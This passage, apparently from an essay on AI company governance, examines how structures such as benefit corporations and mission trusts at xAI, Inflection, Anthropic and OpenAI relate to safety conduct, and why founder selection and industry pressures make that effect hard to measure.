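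In February 2025 Google removed a public promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. OpenAI and Anthropic had already relaxed their own military bans, so the more independent structure that DeepMind's founders wanted might not have prevented this.

### xAI and Inflection

xAI's founder voluntarily adopted a special corporate structure and later gave it up. The company's charter as a Nevada benefit corporation committed it to "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", and a shareholder could sue to enforce this purpose. Gizmodo contrasted this arrangement with that of a listed company, which a regulator and many small shareholders can hold to account. xAI dropped its benefit corporation status in May 2024 but, according to the Future of Life Institute, continued to claim that status in court, most recently in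 May 2025.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) also counts xAI among the companies with novel structures, although xAI had given up its benefit status, and the legal duty that came with it, about a year before the article appeared. The public learned of the change only in August 2025. The article compares xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic with a typical startup, in which venture capital firms receive board seats and preferred shares and can influence hiring and firing.

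The change had no clear effect on xAI's behaviour. Musk controlled the company before and after, and xAI signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in the same month it dropped the status. Its overall grade in the Index fell from D in December 2025 to F in July 2026, when reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But that was two years after the change, and much else had happened by then. Musk had merged xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, where shares with ten votes each give him a clear majority, as Gill Whitehead explains. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

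After leaving Google, Suleyman founded Inflection AI in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman, as a public benefit corporation. It built a friendly chatbot called Pi and raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff to run its own consumer AI business. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and Inflection used the money to give its investors a modest return. Inflection kept its legal form, and its remaining staff turned to selling AI to businesses.

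The people who knew how to build Inflection's models went to work for Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, while the directors' legal duties stayed with Inflection. Nobody had to amend Inflection's charter or persuade its stockholders to abandon the mission. OpenAI's staff had threatened to move to Microsoft four months earlier.

In an essay on new corporate structures that names both Inflection and Anthropic, De Brún and Satija call the public-benefit label a mirage that helps companies avoid regulation. Inflection's fate shows that a mission lock on a company is weak if a richer rival can hire its staff and license its technology. It doesn't show that the founders were insincere, since they may have concluded that a small company could not pay for the computing power that the best models required.

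### Founders who choose the structure

People who worry about the dangers of AI are more likely to give their company a mission guardian, and also more likely to run it cautiously whether or not it has one. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Anthropic as a response to the compromises its founders had seen at OpenAI. The Straits Times notes that the seven founders have stayed together ever since, and they still run the company. If Anthropic behaves better than Meta, the cause could be the trust, the founders, or the employees who joined because of the founders' reputation.

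More data of the same kind would not separate a mission guardian's effect from that of the founders who create it. Suppose concerned founders add two months of safety testing to a typical release, and a guardian adds one. If all concerned founders, and no others, create guardians, their companies test for three months longer than the rest. The gap would be the same if the founders added all three months and the guardian added none. To tell the two cases apart, we need a company whose founders wanted a guardian but didn't get one.

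Google DeepMind is the closest comparison, because its founders asked for independence and Google refused. Anthropic and OpenAI average 2.47 in the Index, compared with 0.93 for the seven companies without a guardian, a gap of 1.54. The gap with Google DeepMind alone is only 0.46, so limiting the comparison to a company whose founders had similar worries removes about 70 per cent of the apparent advantage. This suggests that most of the difference between companies comes from the founders' outlook or from the resources of a leading laboratory. Structure may still have some effect, particularly at Anthropic, but one company is a very small control group, and Google DeepMind now includes thousands of people who had no part in the request for independence.

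Mark Zuckerberg is also protected from pressure by Meta's shareholders, yet Meta scored only half as high as Anthropic.

Companies also influence each other. When one weakens a pledge because its rivals have not made the same promise, it gives them a reason to do the same. One of the Index's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If so, comparing the four companies afterward would hide any good that Anthropic's structure had done earlier by setting an example, as well as any harm it did by failing to prevent the retreat.

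Regulation also makes the companies' conduct more alike. The Future of Life Institute reports that five of the nine companies published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If the law requires every company to publish a framework, publishing one is no longer much evidence of who controls the company. The companies' legal forms are becoming more alike too. In a set of law lectures, Gadinis (2026) describes a "quiet convergence" of the leading laboratories on the public benefit corporation.

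Finally, safety can be good for business. In its filing for the stock-market listing, Anthropic described a culture in which advanced capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, gives a less flattering example. Anthropic has called for the world to build a way to slow or pause AI development, and a coordinated pause would keep competitors from catching up while Anthropic was ahead. Anthropic could have made the same proposal out of sincere concern, and a pause would also limit its own growth. But a leading company can recommend a pause for everyone without giving up its lead, so the proposal is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a loss.

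### Conduct before and after a change of structure

Following one company through a change of structure avoids some of these problems, because many of the same people are in charge before and after. OpenAI, which restructured in October 2025, is the obvious candidate. Its grade in the Index fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept theirs. But OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points, and the Institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer between the two editions.

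Advertising looks like better evidence at first. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that in May 2024 Sam Altman called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort. OpenAI announced personalised ads in January 2026, three months after it removed the cap on investors' returns. In February, Anthropic promised to keep Claude ad-free.

Yet OpenAI's attitude toward advertising had begun to change long before the restructuring. TechCrunch reported in December 2024, when the profit caps were still in place, that ads might be coming to ChatGPT. OpenAI also had hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing, while Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses. A company in OpenAI's position might have turned to advertising under either structure.

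Researchers could account for such trends by measuring the same behaviour at several companies over the same period. Suppose OpenAI gave outside testers an average of 30 days with each new model before the restructuring and 20 days afterwards, while its rivals went from 28 days to 22. Competition and other shared pressures would then explain about six of the ten lost days, and the change of structure might explain the other four.

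That would still only measure how much OpenAI's caution had changed, not whether profit had more influence on it. Suppose that, for similarly dangerous models, an extra $1 billion in expected revenue shortened testing by one day before the restructuring and by three days afterwards. OpenAI would then be tracking profit more closely. Companies have figures for expected revenue and testing time but rarely publish them. They could share them confidentially with an outside evaluator, which could publish the overall pattern without revealing commercial secrets.

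It is also difficult to compare a company's conduct before and after a restructuring, because companies tend to restructure when they need money. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure kept it from going public at a reasonable price, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the terms of their 2025 agreement. If its conduct then worsened, the cause could be the new terms or the shortage of money that led to them.

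A change imposed by law would be more informative. Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. The requirement would cover companies whose founders would never have created one, which would remove much of the problem of founder selection. If it applied only to companies above a certain size, or if one state adopted it before others, researchers could compare companies that were covered with companies that weren't, as they have done with state laws on hospital conversions. But ordinary stockholders would still elect the members of most of these committees. The comparison would therefore test whether giving directors a specific responsibility for safety changes what they do, but not what happens when someone with no stake in the profits chooses the directors.
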